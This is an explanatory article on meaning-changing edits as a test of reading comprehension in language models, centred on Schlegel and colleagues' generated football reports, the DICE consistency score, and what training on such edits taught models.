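# Meaning-changing edits as a test of reading comprehension in language models

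## What the test is and why it was devised

A meaning-changing edit is a small change to a text that changes the correct answer to a question about it. Researchers use such edits to test whether a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce words) bases its answers on a passage's meaning or on superficial clues in its wording. The model answers a question about a passage, someone changes a few words so that a different answer is correct, and the model answers the question again. If it repeats its old answer, it did not process the changed words correctly.

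Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, give the example of a football report in which Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins then scored from 23. The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel. Inserting "almost" before "curled in", with no other change, means that Daniel did not score, so Collins's goal is the only one left and the answer becomes Collins. Schlegel and colleagues call this kind of edit to the passage a semantics-altering modification (SAM).

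The task in the example is reading comprehension, which means answering a question from a supplied passage. Some versions of the task offer a list of choices or let the model write freely. In the version that Schlegel and colleagues use, the answer has to be a run of words in the passage. Given a question Q and a passage P, the model predicts where the answer A begins and ends. The edit turns P into P′ and changes the correct answer to Q from A to a different answer, A′. Researchers usually score the model's answer by exact match or by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 combines the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced.

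### How a shortcut passes an ordinary test

Schlegel and colleagues point out that a model trained only on passages with sentences like "X scored a goal from Y metres" could do well with a rule such as "pick the name next to the largest number and the word goal". The rule correctly gives Daniel for the original report. It also gives Daniel for the edited report, because it ignores whether anybody scored, and 26 is still the largest number and still next to "goal".

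A rule like this is a shortcut because it gives right answers on a dataset without the understanding the dataset is meant to test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and adding more pictures with the same layout could not have distinguished between them.

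The usual way of testing a model can make a shortcut look like comprehension. Developers collect a large set of passages and questions, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts are typically written by crowd workers following the same instructions, so a cue that helps in training also helps on the test. If picking the largest number gives the right answer to nine training items out of ten, it will do so for about nine test items out of ten, and a model that relies on this cue can score about 90% without understanding the passages.

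In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) annotated 50 items from each of six well-known reading datasets, looking for words such as "almost" or "not" that change a sentence's meaning in a way that matters to the question. The only such words they found were negations, in 2% to 4% of the items in three of the datasets. They also trained a very simple classifier to predict which sentences held the evidence for the answer, using only each sentence's position and the words it shared with the question. Its F1 score was 66% on DROP, a dataset of questions that need some arithmetic, and 11% on MS MARCO, which consists of search-engine queries.

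A sample of only fifty items has about a 60% chance of missing a feature that appears in 1% of the dataset. The classifier also performed far worse than the neural networks of its day, so those networks must have been doing more than matching words. But if a dataset rarely contains an "almost" that matters, a high score on it isn't evidence of whether a model understands "almost", which is why the test uses deliberate edits.

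### The four cases

A meaning-preserving edit changes a text without changing the correct answer to a question, for example by replacing "curled in" with "struck" or giving the referee a different name. Whether an edit is meaning-changing or meaning-preserving depends on the question. Inserting "almost" before "curled in" changes the answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" but not the answer to "Who scored from 23 metres?"

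Take a model that answered the original question correctly. After an edit, its answer either changes or stays, and so does the correct answer.

| | The model keeps its answer | The model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct answer has changed** | Undersensitivity | Right, if it moves to the new correct answer |
| **The correct answer is the same** | Right | Oversensitivity |

The condition in the top right cell matters because a model that changes its answer from Daniel to the goalkeeper has responded to the edit but is still wrong.

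The test needs both edits that preserve the meaning and edits that change it, because a model could pass with only one kind without understanding the edits. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score if every edit preserved the meaning. If every edit changed the meaning and each question had two candidate answers, a model could get a perfect score by always switching its answer.

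In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited coding exercises and ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original exercises. When they deleted most of the description but kept the descriptive name of the function, about 85% of the programs still passed. When they swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the old tests. That figure probably overstates how often the models adapted to the change, since programs that were simply broken also failed the old tests. Alongside this result, the 85% looks less like admirable tolerance of noise. Ismailov and Asanova ask for "differential sensitivity", meaning that models should stay steady under noise but respond to edits that matter.

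Training a model to ignore harmless changes can make it worse at noticing changes that matter. The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition, where a common defence was to train models to keep their answer under any change below a certain size. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) observed that the size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to whether it changes what the picture shows. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a larger change may leave it a 3. A low size limit therefore leaves the model vulnerable to larger harmless changes, while a high one requires it to keep answering "3" for some pictures that people see as a 5. One model was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under changes up to a given size. On pictures changed by no more than that, it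 agreed with human labellers 60% of the time when an algorithm had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had made them.

Those figures are for handwritten digits and should not be generalized. The reasoning does apply to text, which may well be the harder case: adding the single word "almost" changes the answer, while a full paraphrase replaces a dozen words and leaves the answer the same. A model trained to ignore all one-word edits would necessarily be wrong about Naomi Daniel.

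An earlier and better-known test added text instead of changing it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended to each passage a sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. The correct answers had not changed, so these errors count as oversensitive in the table, which classifies responses by behaviour, not by cause. Jia and Liang traced the errors to the opposite problem, that the models were "overly stable" and could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it.

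Distractors have continued to lower models' scores since then, though by less. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 7 F1 points with two plausible fake paragraphs in the input and 14 with four. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that the first few misleading passages in a long input cause much of the damage.

### Consistency and its arithmetic

A model's two answers to a pair of items are more informative when considered together than separately. Consistency is the share of groups of related items in which a model answers every item correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced this measure for contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items that people edit by hand so that the correct answers differ.

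Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, give a pair of questions about two plant genera, Marsilea and Brabejum. The first is which genus has more species (Marsilea), and the second is which has fewer (Brabejum). A model that answers "Marsilea" whenever that name appears gets one of the two right. Over many such pairs, its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

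For a less extreme example, suppose a model sees 100 pairs, each with an original and an edited item, and gets 80 originals and 80 edited items right. It gets both items right in 60 pairs if its errors never fall in the same pair, and in 80 pairs if they always do. So an accuracy of 80% is compatible with any consistency from 60% to 80%. If the errors are independent, meaning that failing one item of a pair makes failing the other no more or less likely, the expected consistency is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In general, with accuracy p on the originals and q on the edited items, consistency is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q, and its expected value under independence is p × q.

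Models at the two ends of the range fail in different ways. At 80%, the model gets both versions of some passages wrong and both versions of the rest right. At 60%, every edited item the model gets wrong comes from a pair whose original it got right. Undersensitivity would produce this result, but so would a model giving a third, unrelated answer to the edited item. One has to look at the wrong answers to tell which happened.

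Johnson and Marasović turn the comparison with chance into a measure. Suppose a model has a correct answers spread over n pairs. If every way of placing them among the 2n items is equally likely, the probability that exactly c pairs are fully correct is

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the c complete pairs, then the ways to choose which remaining pairs hold a single correct answer, then the two possible positions of each of those single answers. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the model's actual c, which is the chance that an equally accurate model would be no more consistent if its correct answers were placed at random. In their example, one model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and another has 75% and 55%. The second model is better to use, but its relative consistency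 is 37%, compared with 93% for the first. This is because independent errors would give the second model about 56% consistency and the first only about 42%.

The formula treats all items as equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. In practice, a difficult passage tends to be difficult in both versions, so errors cluster in the same pairs. This raises consistency above chance even if the model isn't especially sensitive to the edit. Consistency also depends on group size. At 80% accuracy with independent errors, it is 64% for pairs and 41% for groups of four, so figures from tests with different group sizes are not comparable.

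Average accuracy can also stay almost the same when individual answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic problems without changing the correct answers. After one edit, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, went from 81.2% to 82.1%, but the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16% of the edited problems.

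### What it can mean to track meaning

Experiments can't easily settle whether a model "understands" a passage, but they can test the narrower claim that its answers depend on the content that determines the correct answer and on nothing else.

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) quantifies a claim of this form for school arithmetic. For example, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model must say how many he has now. The experimenters change the numbers so that the total changes, change them but keep the total the same (10 and 15, for instance), or tell a different story that calls for the same sum. In each case they record how often the model's answer changes. A model that tracks the problem changes its answer after the first kind of edit but not after the other two. Stolfo and colleagues call the wanted changes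 sensitivity and the absence of unwanted ones robustness. They found that among older GPT-style models without extra training to follow instructions, larger models tended to be more sensitive but not necessarily more robust.

A pass covers only the set of edits tested. For example, a model could learn to skip any sentence containing "almost". It would then answer correctly about Daniel's near miss but go wrong on "Almost everyone in the ground saw Daniel curl in a goal from 26 metres". Schlegel and colleagues accept that high scores on their own test do not establish that models comprehend, though low scores suggest that models get around comprehension. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) similarly warns that a model may learn to evade the particular attack used in the distractor test.

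A failure also needs careful interpretation. The model may have missed the edit, or it may have been unable to handle questions about distances at all. Its answer to the original item helps to tell these apart, and DICE, the score that Schlegel and colleagues devised, includes this check. The marking may also be wrong. In one sample of 200 answers examined for *The First Drop of Ink*, automatic string matching had marked 36 as wrong although their meaning was right.

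Deciding which edits a good test should contain requires a view of what reading comprehension is. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, take theirs from psychology. In the account they adopt, a human reader builds three representations of a text: the words and their grammar, the individual propositions with their local links, and a "situation model", which is a coherent picture of the circumstances based on both the text and background knowledge. In the edited football report, the proposition is that Daniel came close to scoring from 26 metres, and the situation is a match in which the farthest goal came from 23 metres. A reader has to be able to revise that picture when the text changes. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that one way to test this is to ask the same question about several modified passages that describe slightly different situations.

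They are concerned with what a score entitles anyone to conclude, which psychologists call construct validity, and do not require a machine to read as people do. They divide construct validity into six aspects and give most weight to whether a question tests the process it is supposed to test, so they call for shortcut-proof questions. One check they propose is to remove the feature a question is meant to depend on and see whether people can still answer. If people can, the question did not need that feature. "Who scored the farthest goal?" passes this check in the edited report, because removing "almost" would change a reader's answer to Daniel.

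A test built from small edits does less well on coverage, another of the six aspects. It can show that an answer depends on "almost", but it does not test most of what Sugawara and colleagues place in the situation model, such as the aims of the people in a story or what would have happened otherwise. A model might interpret every "almost" in the match report correctly and still be unable to explain why Daniel shot from so far out.

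## Generated football reports: the 2021 experiment

The report about Naomi Daniel is one of 4,200 that a program wrote. Schlegel and colleagues built the program to avoid the drawbacks of editing existing passages. Experts can edit them by hand, but this is expensive and has to be repeated for every new dataset. A program can insert "almost" into them, but it can't determine whether the correct answer has changed, so a person has to check each item. A program that makes up the match itself has a record of the events, so it can work out the correct answer before and after the edit. Schlegel and colleagues published the study in May 2021 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, and its results describe the reading models of that time.

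### Six kinds of edit

Every edit turns a goal into something that did not happen. There are six kinds, shown here on the phrase "curled in".

| Kind of edit | Edited phrase |
|---|---|
| Modal negation | couldn't curl in |
| Adverbial modification | almost curled in |
| Implicit negation | was prevented from curling in |
| Explicit negation | didn't succeed in curling in |
| Polarity reversing | lacked the nerve to curl in |
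| Negated polarity preserving | wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in |

The names of the last two kinds come from linguists' work on expressions that imply whether something happened. If Daniel "lacked the nerve to" shoot, she did not shoot, even though the sentence contains no "not". The expression reverses the polarity of the words after it, from "happened" to "did not happen". "Found the opportunity to" preserves the polarity, so a sentence that uses it needs a negation to mean that no goal was scored.

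The six edits differ in wording but change the meaning in the same way. A follow-up paper, *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2024), writes all of them as a single operation, λv.¬v, which takes the meaning of a verb phrase and returns its negation. The 2021 set has no edits that use an adjective to cancel its noun ("a disallowed goal") or a connecting word to change the meaning, so a model could handle all six edits and still misread these. Viktor Schlegel's doctoral thesis, *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding* (2021), has an example with a connecting word, in which a stray ball flies towards the goal "without homing into" it.

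### How the program writes a report

The program starts from a type of question. Some types are about the first, last, farthest or closest goal. Others are about who scored before a certain player was fouled, or which of two players assisted the earlier goal. The answer is always a name or number in the passage.

Each type of question has a content plan, a list of conditions the match must meet for the edit to change the correct answer. For "Who scored the farthest goal?" the match must have at least two goals, and the program must edit the description of the farthest one. If it added "almost" to the description of Amanda Collins's goal from 23 metres, Daniel's would still be the farthest and the correct answer would stay the same.

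Next, the program generates events that fit the plan. At this stage, each event is only a short record. For example, player 4 scores from 26 metres, with an adverbial edit to be applied, and then player 2 scores from 23 metres. These records already determine both answers, which are player 4 if the first goal counts and player 2 if it doesn't. Other events fill the rest of the match.

The program produces no text until this point. For each event, it picks a template, which is a sentence with slots for a connecting phrase, the player's name, a possible edit, a verb and a distance. A small grammar supplies words for the slots. Some choices depend on the sentence's position, because "After the kickoff" can open only the first sentence. For the baseline passage, the program leaves the edit slot empty. For the edited passage, it fills the slot and, where necessary, changes the form of the verb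 ("couldn't curl in"). For the control passage, it deletes the sentence.

Schlegel and colleagues took the wording from match reports in the *Guardian* and Wikipedia pages about World Cup finals. They ran these through language-analysis software, then sorted and corrected the output by hand to produce 25 templates and 230 grammar rules. On average, the rules can produce about 780,000 wordings of a given event. A report has six sentences, one per event, and averages 174 words. A model has to choose among about eleven different names and seven numbers in each report. The program puts one, two or three edits into a passage. With three edits, a model has to disregard three goals.

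### The control passage and the DICE score

A model that answers incorrectly about the edited report may have missed the "almost", or it may be unfamiliar with football reports and questions that compare distances. Machine-learning researchers call the second problem domain shift, meaning that the test material differs from the training material in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. Both problems lower consistency, so a low consistency score doesn't show which one caused the errors.

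The baseline and control passages help separate the possible causes of a wrong answer on the edited passage. A model that names Daniel for the baseline passage can evidently handle a football report and the question. The control passage omits Daniel's sentence, so the correct answer is Collins, as it is in the edited passage. A model that gets this right can find Collins when Daniel's sentence is absent. If the same model then names the wrong player for the edited passage, the edited sentence is the most likely cause, because it is the only difference between the edited passage and the control.

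A model can get both the baseline and control passages right without understanding them, by picking the name next to the largest number. This shortcut still works once Daniel's sentence is removed, because it then leads to Collins. A model that used it would qualify on every triple of this type but fail all of them.

Schlegel and colleagues relaxed the usual exact-match rule for scoring answers. In early trials, models often found the right information but marked slightly too many words, such as "from 26 metres" where the expected answer was "26 metres". The relaxed rule accepts an answer that contains the expected answer and is at most five words long. The limit stops a model from scoring by returning a whole sentence. Its exact value hardly matters, since lower limits changed one model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

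The score is called Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation, or DICE. Let B⁺, E⁺ and C⁺ be the sets of triples for which a model answers the baseline, edited and control passage correctly. Then

$$\text{DICE} = \frac{|B^+ \cap E^+ \cap C^+|}{|B^+ \cap C^+|}$$

The score is the fraction of triples in which the model gets the edited passage right, out of those in which it gets both the baseline and the control right.

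To take an invented example, suppose a model is tested on 1,000 triples and is right on both the baseline and the control in 500 of them. In 95 of these 500, it is also right on the edited passage, so its DICE is 95/500, or 19%. The other 500 triples don't affect the score, however the model did on their edited passages. With 500 qualifying triples, the usual 95% margin of error is a little over three percentage points.

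Two experiments support the idea that DICE measures the response to the edit and not unfamiliarity with football. In the first, Schlegel and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on 12,000 generated reports that contained no edits. This training made the model familiar with football reports, yet its DICE was 2%. In the second, from the 2024 paper, they added 1,000 unedited reports to the training data of a similar model, RoBERTa-base, and its score went from 11% to 9%, a change within the margin of error. The 2024 scores use a simpler formula that leaves out the control passage. Practice on unedited reports may even encourage the mistake, because every goal mentioned in such a report really happened.

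### What the models did

Schlegel and colleagues tested twelve model configurations. Eleven were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models since: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and T5, each in several sizes. The twelfth, BiDAF, was an older network that they included for comparison. They fine-tuned each configuration, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, and did so separately on four reading datasets:

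- SQuAD, with questions about Wikipedia passages
- HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from more than one passage
- NewsQA, with questions about news articles by people who had not seen the article
- DROP, with questions that need some arithmetic

From NewsQA and DROP, the 2021 experiment kept only the questions whose answer appears word for word in the passage. It trained 48 models, none of them on generated football reports.

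The average DICE was 19%. On triples where a model answered both the baseline and the control correctly, it still got about four in five edited passages wrong. Choosing at random among the names and numbers in the passage would have scored 5%. The table gives DICE for the older network and for the larger versions of the others, next to their F1 on SQuAD's own test questions.

| Model | F1 on SQuAD | DICE after SQuAD | DICE after HotpotQA | DICE after NewsQA | DICE after DROP | Average DICE |
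|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77% | 12% | 4% | 13% | 18% | 11% |
| BERT-large | 89% | 15% | 14% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93% | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| T5-large | 93% | 21% | 29% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| ALBERT-xl | 94% | 19% | 21% | 29% | 40% | 27% |
| ALBERT-xxl | 94% | 29% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 27% |

The best result, 40% for ALBERT-xl after training on DROP, looks like an outlier. No other model reached more than 29%, and the larger ALBERT-xxl scored only 23% after the same training.

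Larger models generally did better. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average DICE was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orderings. (ALBERT reuses the same parameters in layer after layer, so Schlegel and colleagues counted them once for each use.) The gap between small and large models was much smaller in ordinary test scores. From the smallest to the largest ALBERT, average F1 on the four datasets rose by 13% in relative terms, while average DICE nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%. Schlegel and colleagues attribute this to the many easy questions in ordinary datasets, which small models also answer, so weak and strong models get similar scores.

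More varied training data did not help. ALBERT-xl scored 20% after training on a mixture of all four datasets, compared with an average of 27% when trained on each dataset separately.

The wording of the edit made some difference. Explicit negation ("didn't succeed in") was the easiest kind, with an average DICE of 26%. The paper's main text gives this kind the wrong label number, but the appendix, which lists the kinds by name, confirms the score. Negated polarity preserving came next at 23%, then modal negation and implicit negation at 20% each, polarity reversing at 18%, and adverbial modification ("almost") at 14%. The three kinds with "n't" in the examples above scored 20% to 26%, and the three without it scored 14% to 20%, so the models may have been relying to some extent on a familiar negative ending. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that "almost" is harder because it is usually a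 word of degree, with a subtler effect than "didn't".

Scores also fell as the number of edits rose, from 23% for passages with one edit to 19% with two and 16% with three. Each additional edit gives the model another chance to mistake a missed goal for a real one.

A model that answered an edited passage wrongly could in principle have named any of the other players in it. In 82% of the errors that DICE counts, the model repeated its answer to the baseline passage. This is undersensitivity in the strict sense, because the models answered as if the strange expression were not there, rather than being confused by it. The average DICE was 19%, so the models erred on 81% of qualifying triples and repeated the baseline answer on about two thirds of all qualifying triples.

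People did much better, with crowd workers getting 87% (± 7 points) of 100 edited passages right. Each passage had one reader, who was not told it had been edited. Ignoring the edit accounted for 38% of the errors, or about five passages. The rest were other mistakes, such as giving a distance in answer to a "When" question.

### The search for a cause

Lack of exposure to words such as "almost" can't explain the models' results. Schlegel and colleagues searched the fine-tuning passages for expressions of the hardest kind, adverbial modification, and found them in 5% of the passages in SQuAD and DROP, 14% in HotpotQA and 22% in NewsQA. The general text used in the models' original training must also have contained "almost" many times.

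From each dataset, they then sampled 100 passages in which "almost", "nearly" or "all but" appeared within 100 characters of the expected answer. For each of the 647 questions about these passages, an annotator judged whether removing the expression would change the correct answer.

| What the annotator found | Questions |
|---|---|
| Removing the expression would not change the answer | 522 |
| The expression was part of the question or the answer | 61 |
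| The match was a mistake, such as "all but" in the sense of "everyone except" | 36 |
| The dataset's answer ignored the expression | 27 |
| Removing the expression would change the answer | 1 |

A second annotator checked a fifth of the passages and agreed closely with the first. In 27 cases, the dataset's answer ignored the expression. For instance, a passage might begin a sentence with "Nearly half of" while the dataset gives "half" as the correct answer. The sample therefore had 27 questions that rewarded a model for ignoring the expression for every one that rewarded it for taking the expression into account.

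Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models ignored the edits because their training almost never required them to notice such changes. The evidence is circumstantial, since counting examples in training data doesn't prove what a model learned from them, but several other results are consistent with this explanation. Explicit negation was the easiest kind of edit for the models, and in the earlier survey of reading datasets, negations were the only meaning-changing words that affected any answer. Training BERT-base on edited reports raised its DICE to 98%, though this doesn't settle what the model learned from them.

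A smaller result may have the same cause. Models trained on HotpotQA and DROP averaged 20%, slightly higher than those trained on SQuAD (18%) and NewsQA (17%). Schlegel and colleagues attribute this to the more complex reasoning that HotpotQA and DROP demand. But according to Schlegel's thesis, the survey found negations that mattered in 2% of the HotpotQA items and 4% of the DROP items, and none in the NewsQA items. The differences in score are small and the survey covered only 50 items per dataset, so either or both explanations could be right.

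The search's one real gap is that it covered only "almost" and its near-synonyms, while the models also did badly on the other five kinds of edit. Nobody counted how often phrases like "was prevented from" or "lacked the nerve to" decide an answer in these datasets. They are very unlikely to do so often, but the count of one in 647 doesn't apply to them.

### Weak points of the design

Generated text can be odd in ways that cause a model to make errors unrelated to meaning. "Naomi Daniel lacked the nerve to curl in a goal from 26 metres away" is grammatical, but no reporter would write it. Schlegel and colleagues compared their reports with the most similar human-written passages they could find, the American football reports in DROP. On average, two generated reports shared 22% of their words, while two human-written ones shared 16%. On a combined index of naturalness, based on features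 that correlate with human ratings of essays, the generated reports scored 0.65 and the human-written ones 0.68.

These figures are only partly reassuring, because the index uses simple features, such as how many verbs neighbouring sentences share. The generated text scored better than the human text on that feature, which Schlegel and colleagues found surprising in 2024. This may be because the program never uses the same template twice in a report. Schlegel and colleagues also note that human reports contain sentences that describe no event in the match, such as one about a team coming home after a win. The generated reports have none. Untrained readers got 87% of the edited passages right, which is better evidence that the text is usable.

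The program also leaves patterns that a model can exploit if it trains on the reports. Schlegel and colleagues trained BERT-base on generated reports with every word of the question hidden except possible answers. It still answered correctly on 28% of the edited passages, twice the rate of a random guess among answers of the right type. This problem affects high scores from models trained on the reports, but the 48 models in the main experiment never trained on them and so could not have learned these patterns.

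A weakness of DICE is that it discards every triple on which the model fails the baseline or the control, which for weak models is most of them. After training on SQuAD, BERT-base got about 19% of the baseline passages right, so at most about 800 of the 4,200 triples can have counted. BiDAF scored 18% after training on DROP, with a margin of 12 points, which implies only about 40 qualifying triples. Scores also vary by chance with the reports the program generates. BERT-base scored 13% in the main experiment but averaged 16% over five newly generated sets. Differences of two or three points between weak models therefore mean very little.

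A small denominator could even put two models in the wrong order. In his thesis, Schlegel imagines one model that qualifies on 10% of the triples and gets 75% of those edited passages right, and another that qualifies on 50% and gets 50% of its edited passages right. The first has the higher DICE, 75% against 50%, but it gets all three passages right in only 7.5% of the triples, compared with 25% for the second. Schlegel recommends publishing the number of qualifying triples along with the score. The main results table doesn't include these numbers, but he reports that in practice the models with higher DICE also tended to qualify on more triples.

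The comparison with people is inexact because the crowd workers saw only edited passages, so their 87% is plain accuracy and not a DICE score. Schlegel and colleagues call it a lower bound on human DICE, assuming that people would get every baseline and control passage right. Under that assumption, the two figures are equal. Without it, human DICE could be somewhat lower or higher. Suppose people would get both the baseline and control passages right in 80 of 100 triples. Their DICE could then range from 84%, if all 13 errors on edited passages fell among those 80, to 100%, if none did. The main finding holds across this range, because the best model scored 40% and most scored below 20%.

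A more serious limitation is that every edit in the set cancels the event it modifies. The set has no meaning-preserving edits, such as "scored from almost 25 metres", where the goal still counts, so DICE would not expose a model that had merely learned to skip sentences containing "almost".

### Models since 2021

Nobody appears to have published results on this set, or a close copy, for a model from 2025 or 2026. The most recent run, in the 2024 paper, used only RoBERTa-base, a model from 2019. The 19% figure therefore comes from models that were tiny by 2026 standards and could do little except mark a run of words in a passage. It would be surprising if a leading 2026 model scored anywhere near 19%, given how far DICE rose with size even among the models of 2020, but that is a guess.

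Running the experiment on current models would not be difficult. Schlegel and colleagues released their code, which generates reports of fictional matches, so it can produce new ones that no model has seen in training. Schlegel's thesis also shows how to adapt the set for models that write free-form answers, as current ones do. For example, the question could be "How many goals were scored in the match?", to which the answer changes from two to one when Daniel almost scores. The edit could also leave a question without an answer. If Daniel's goal was the only one before Collins's, inserting "almost" leaves no answer to "Who scored before Amanda Collins?"

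*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest recent test, though only distantly related. It examines whether models wrongly infer that an action in progress was completed. If someone was running, it follows that they ran, but someone who was building a house may never have built one. The study tested seven models with downloadable weights on such inferences, without giving them any worked examples. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, got 98% right with verbs like "run" and 2% with verbs like "build", as it would if it treated nearly every such inference as valid. Most of the models also did badly when the text explicitly described an interruption, such as a storm destroying the frame of a building before the roof was on.

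That mistake resembles crediting Daniel with a goal she almost scored, because in both cases the model treats an event as complete although the text rules it out. But the task is to judge whether a statement follows from a short text, rather than to answer a question about a passage before and after an edit. The result shows that some fairly recent open models make a related error, but it doesn't estimate how they, or stronger models, would score on the football reports.

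## Training models on the edits

Models that had not been trained on the football reports got most of the edited passages wrong, but a model trained on them passes easily. That model may have learned how "almost" changes a sentence's meaning, or found a new shortcut.

### Hiding the question or the passage

The BERT-base model that reached a DICE of 98% had trained on both baseline and edited versions of 12,000 generated reports. The training and test reports used different sentence templates, so the model can't simply have memorised sentences, but it could have exploited patterns in how the program builds a report. Schlegel and colleagues checked for such patterns with the copy that was given only the names and numbers in the question, and with another that was given the whole question but only the names and numbers in the passage.

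| | Baseline passages right | Edited passages right | Control passages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that saw everything | 81% | 79% | 76% |
| Question hidden | 20% | 28% | 26% |
| Passage hidden | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| Random guess among answers of the right type | 14% | 14% | 26% |
| Random guess among all names and numbers | 6% | 5% | 8% |

(DICE is higher than any of these accuracies because it counts only the triples on which the model got both the baseline and the control right.)

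With everything in the passage hidden except the names and numbers, which stayed in their original order, the model still got 29% of the baseline passages right, twice the rate of an informed guess. A model asked for the farthest goal can find the largest number and pick the name beside it. This doesn't work on the edited passages, where the word "almost" is also hidden, and accuracy there was only 5%.

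With the question hidden, the model did best on the edited passages, probably because the program edits goals that matter to the question, so a phrase like "lacked the nerve to" is a clue to what the question is about. Schlegel and colleagues accept that such patterns explain part of the 98%. They see another sign of them in the control passages, which have five sentences instead of six and on which the model given the full input did slightly worse.

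Neither of the restricted copies got more than 29% right on any kind of passage, while the model that saw everything got roughly 80%. That model must have been using the words of both the question and the passage. But hiding the words can't show how it used them, because a model following the rule "skip any sentence containing 'almost'" would need to see the word "almost" just as much as a model that understood the sentence.

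### A thousand edited examples

The 2024 paper by Schlegel and colleagues examined how much training on edits a model needs. RoBERTa-base, trained on SQuAD alone, had a DICE of 11%, in the version of the score that omits the control passage. With 1,000 edited reports added to the training data, it scored 92%. With 500 edited and 500 baseline reports, it scored 87%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text attributes the 92% to the mixed set. One of the two must be a mistake, though the score is around 90% either way. The model's accuracy on SQuAD's own questions did not fall.

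Schlegel and colleagues then varied the number of edited reports from 50 to 5,000 and tested the models on types of question and kinds of edit missing from their training, and on passages with two or three edits after training on passages with one. Between 500 and 1,000 examples were usually enough for a DICE above 80%. This looks like generalisation, because a model that had learned only about "couldn't" would be unlikely to do well on "was prevented from".

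The one exception was adverbs such as "almost" and "nearly". When the training data had none, the models did badly on them, and did worse the more they were trained on the other kinds of edit. The verb forms may explain this. "Almost curled in" is the only one of the six edits that leaves "curled" unchanged. The other five turn it into "curl" or "curling". A model could therefore pass all five by learning that "curled" means a goal and the other forms don't, and more training would make it more confident that "almost curled in" describes a goal. Schlegel and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for both the generalisation and the exception.

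### A harmless "almost"

In the 2024 paper, Schlegel and colleagues also used meaning-preserving edits, which the 2021 set lacks, to test what the models had learned. These edits move the adverb from the verb to the distance, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away", so the goal still counts. They tested models trained on SQuAD plus 500 baseline and 500 edited reports.

On the ordinary edits with "almost" and similar words, these models had a DICE of 94%. They got 64% of the baseline passages and 75% of the edited ones right, but only 0.03% of the passages with a harmless "almost".

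That is far worse than guessing, which would get about one in twenty right, so the models must have been following a rule that is reliably wrong on these passages. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to ignore any sentence containing such a word when looking for the answer. The training data didn't discourage this, because "almost" always meant that no goal was scored in the examples the models practised on.

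Before this training, models tended to ignore "almost", which happens to be correct when the word only qualifies a distance. The training made them oversensitive instead of undersensitive, and this change raised their DICE score from about one in ten to more than nine in ten.

### When a pass is informative

In the 2024 paper, Schlegel and colleagues repeat their warning that a challenge set, a test built to probe one ability, can only reveal gaps. They advise against training models on challenge sets and suggest seeking improvements through better model designs or through training data from other sources.

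The warning is right about their own test but too strong as a general principle, because how much we can learn from a pass depends on which other rules would also pass. The table below compares three simple rules on four sentences about Naomi Daniel. The first two follow the patterns in the 2024 paper, and the last two are invented.

| Sentence | Was there a goal? | Ignore "almost" | Skip every sentence with "almost" | Skip the sentence if "almost" comes before a verb |
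|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel almost curled in a goal from 26 metres | No | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Daniel curled in a goal from almost 26 metres | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Daniel, who almost missed the match, curled in a goal from 26 metres | Yes | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Daniel came within inches of curling in a goal from 26 metres | No | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

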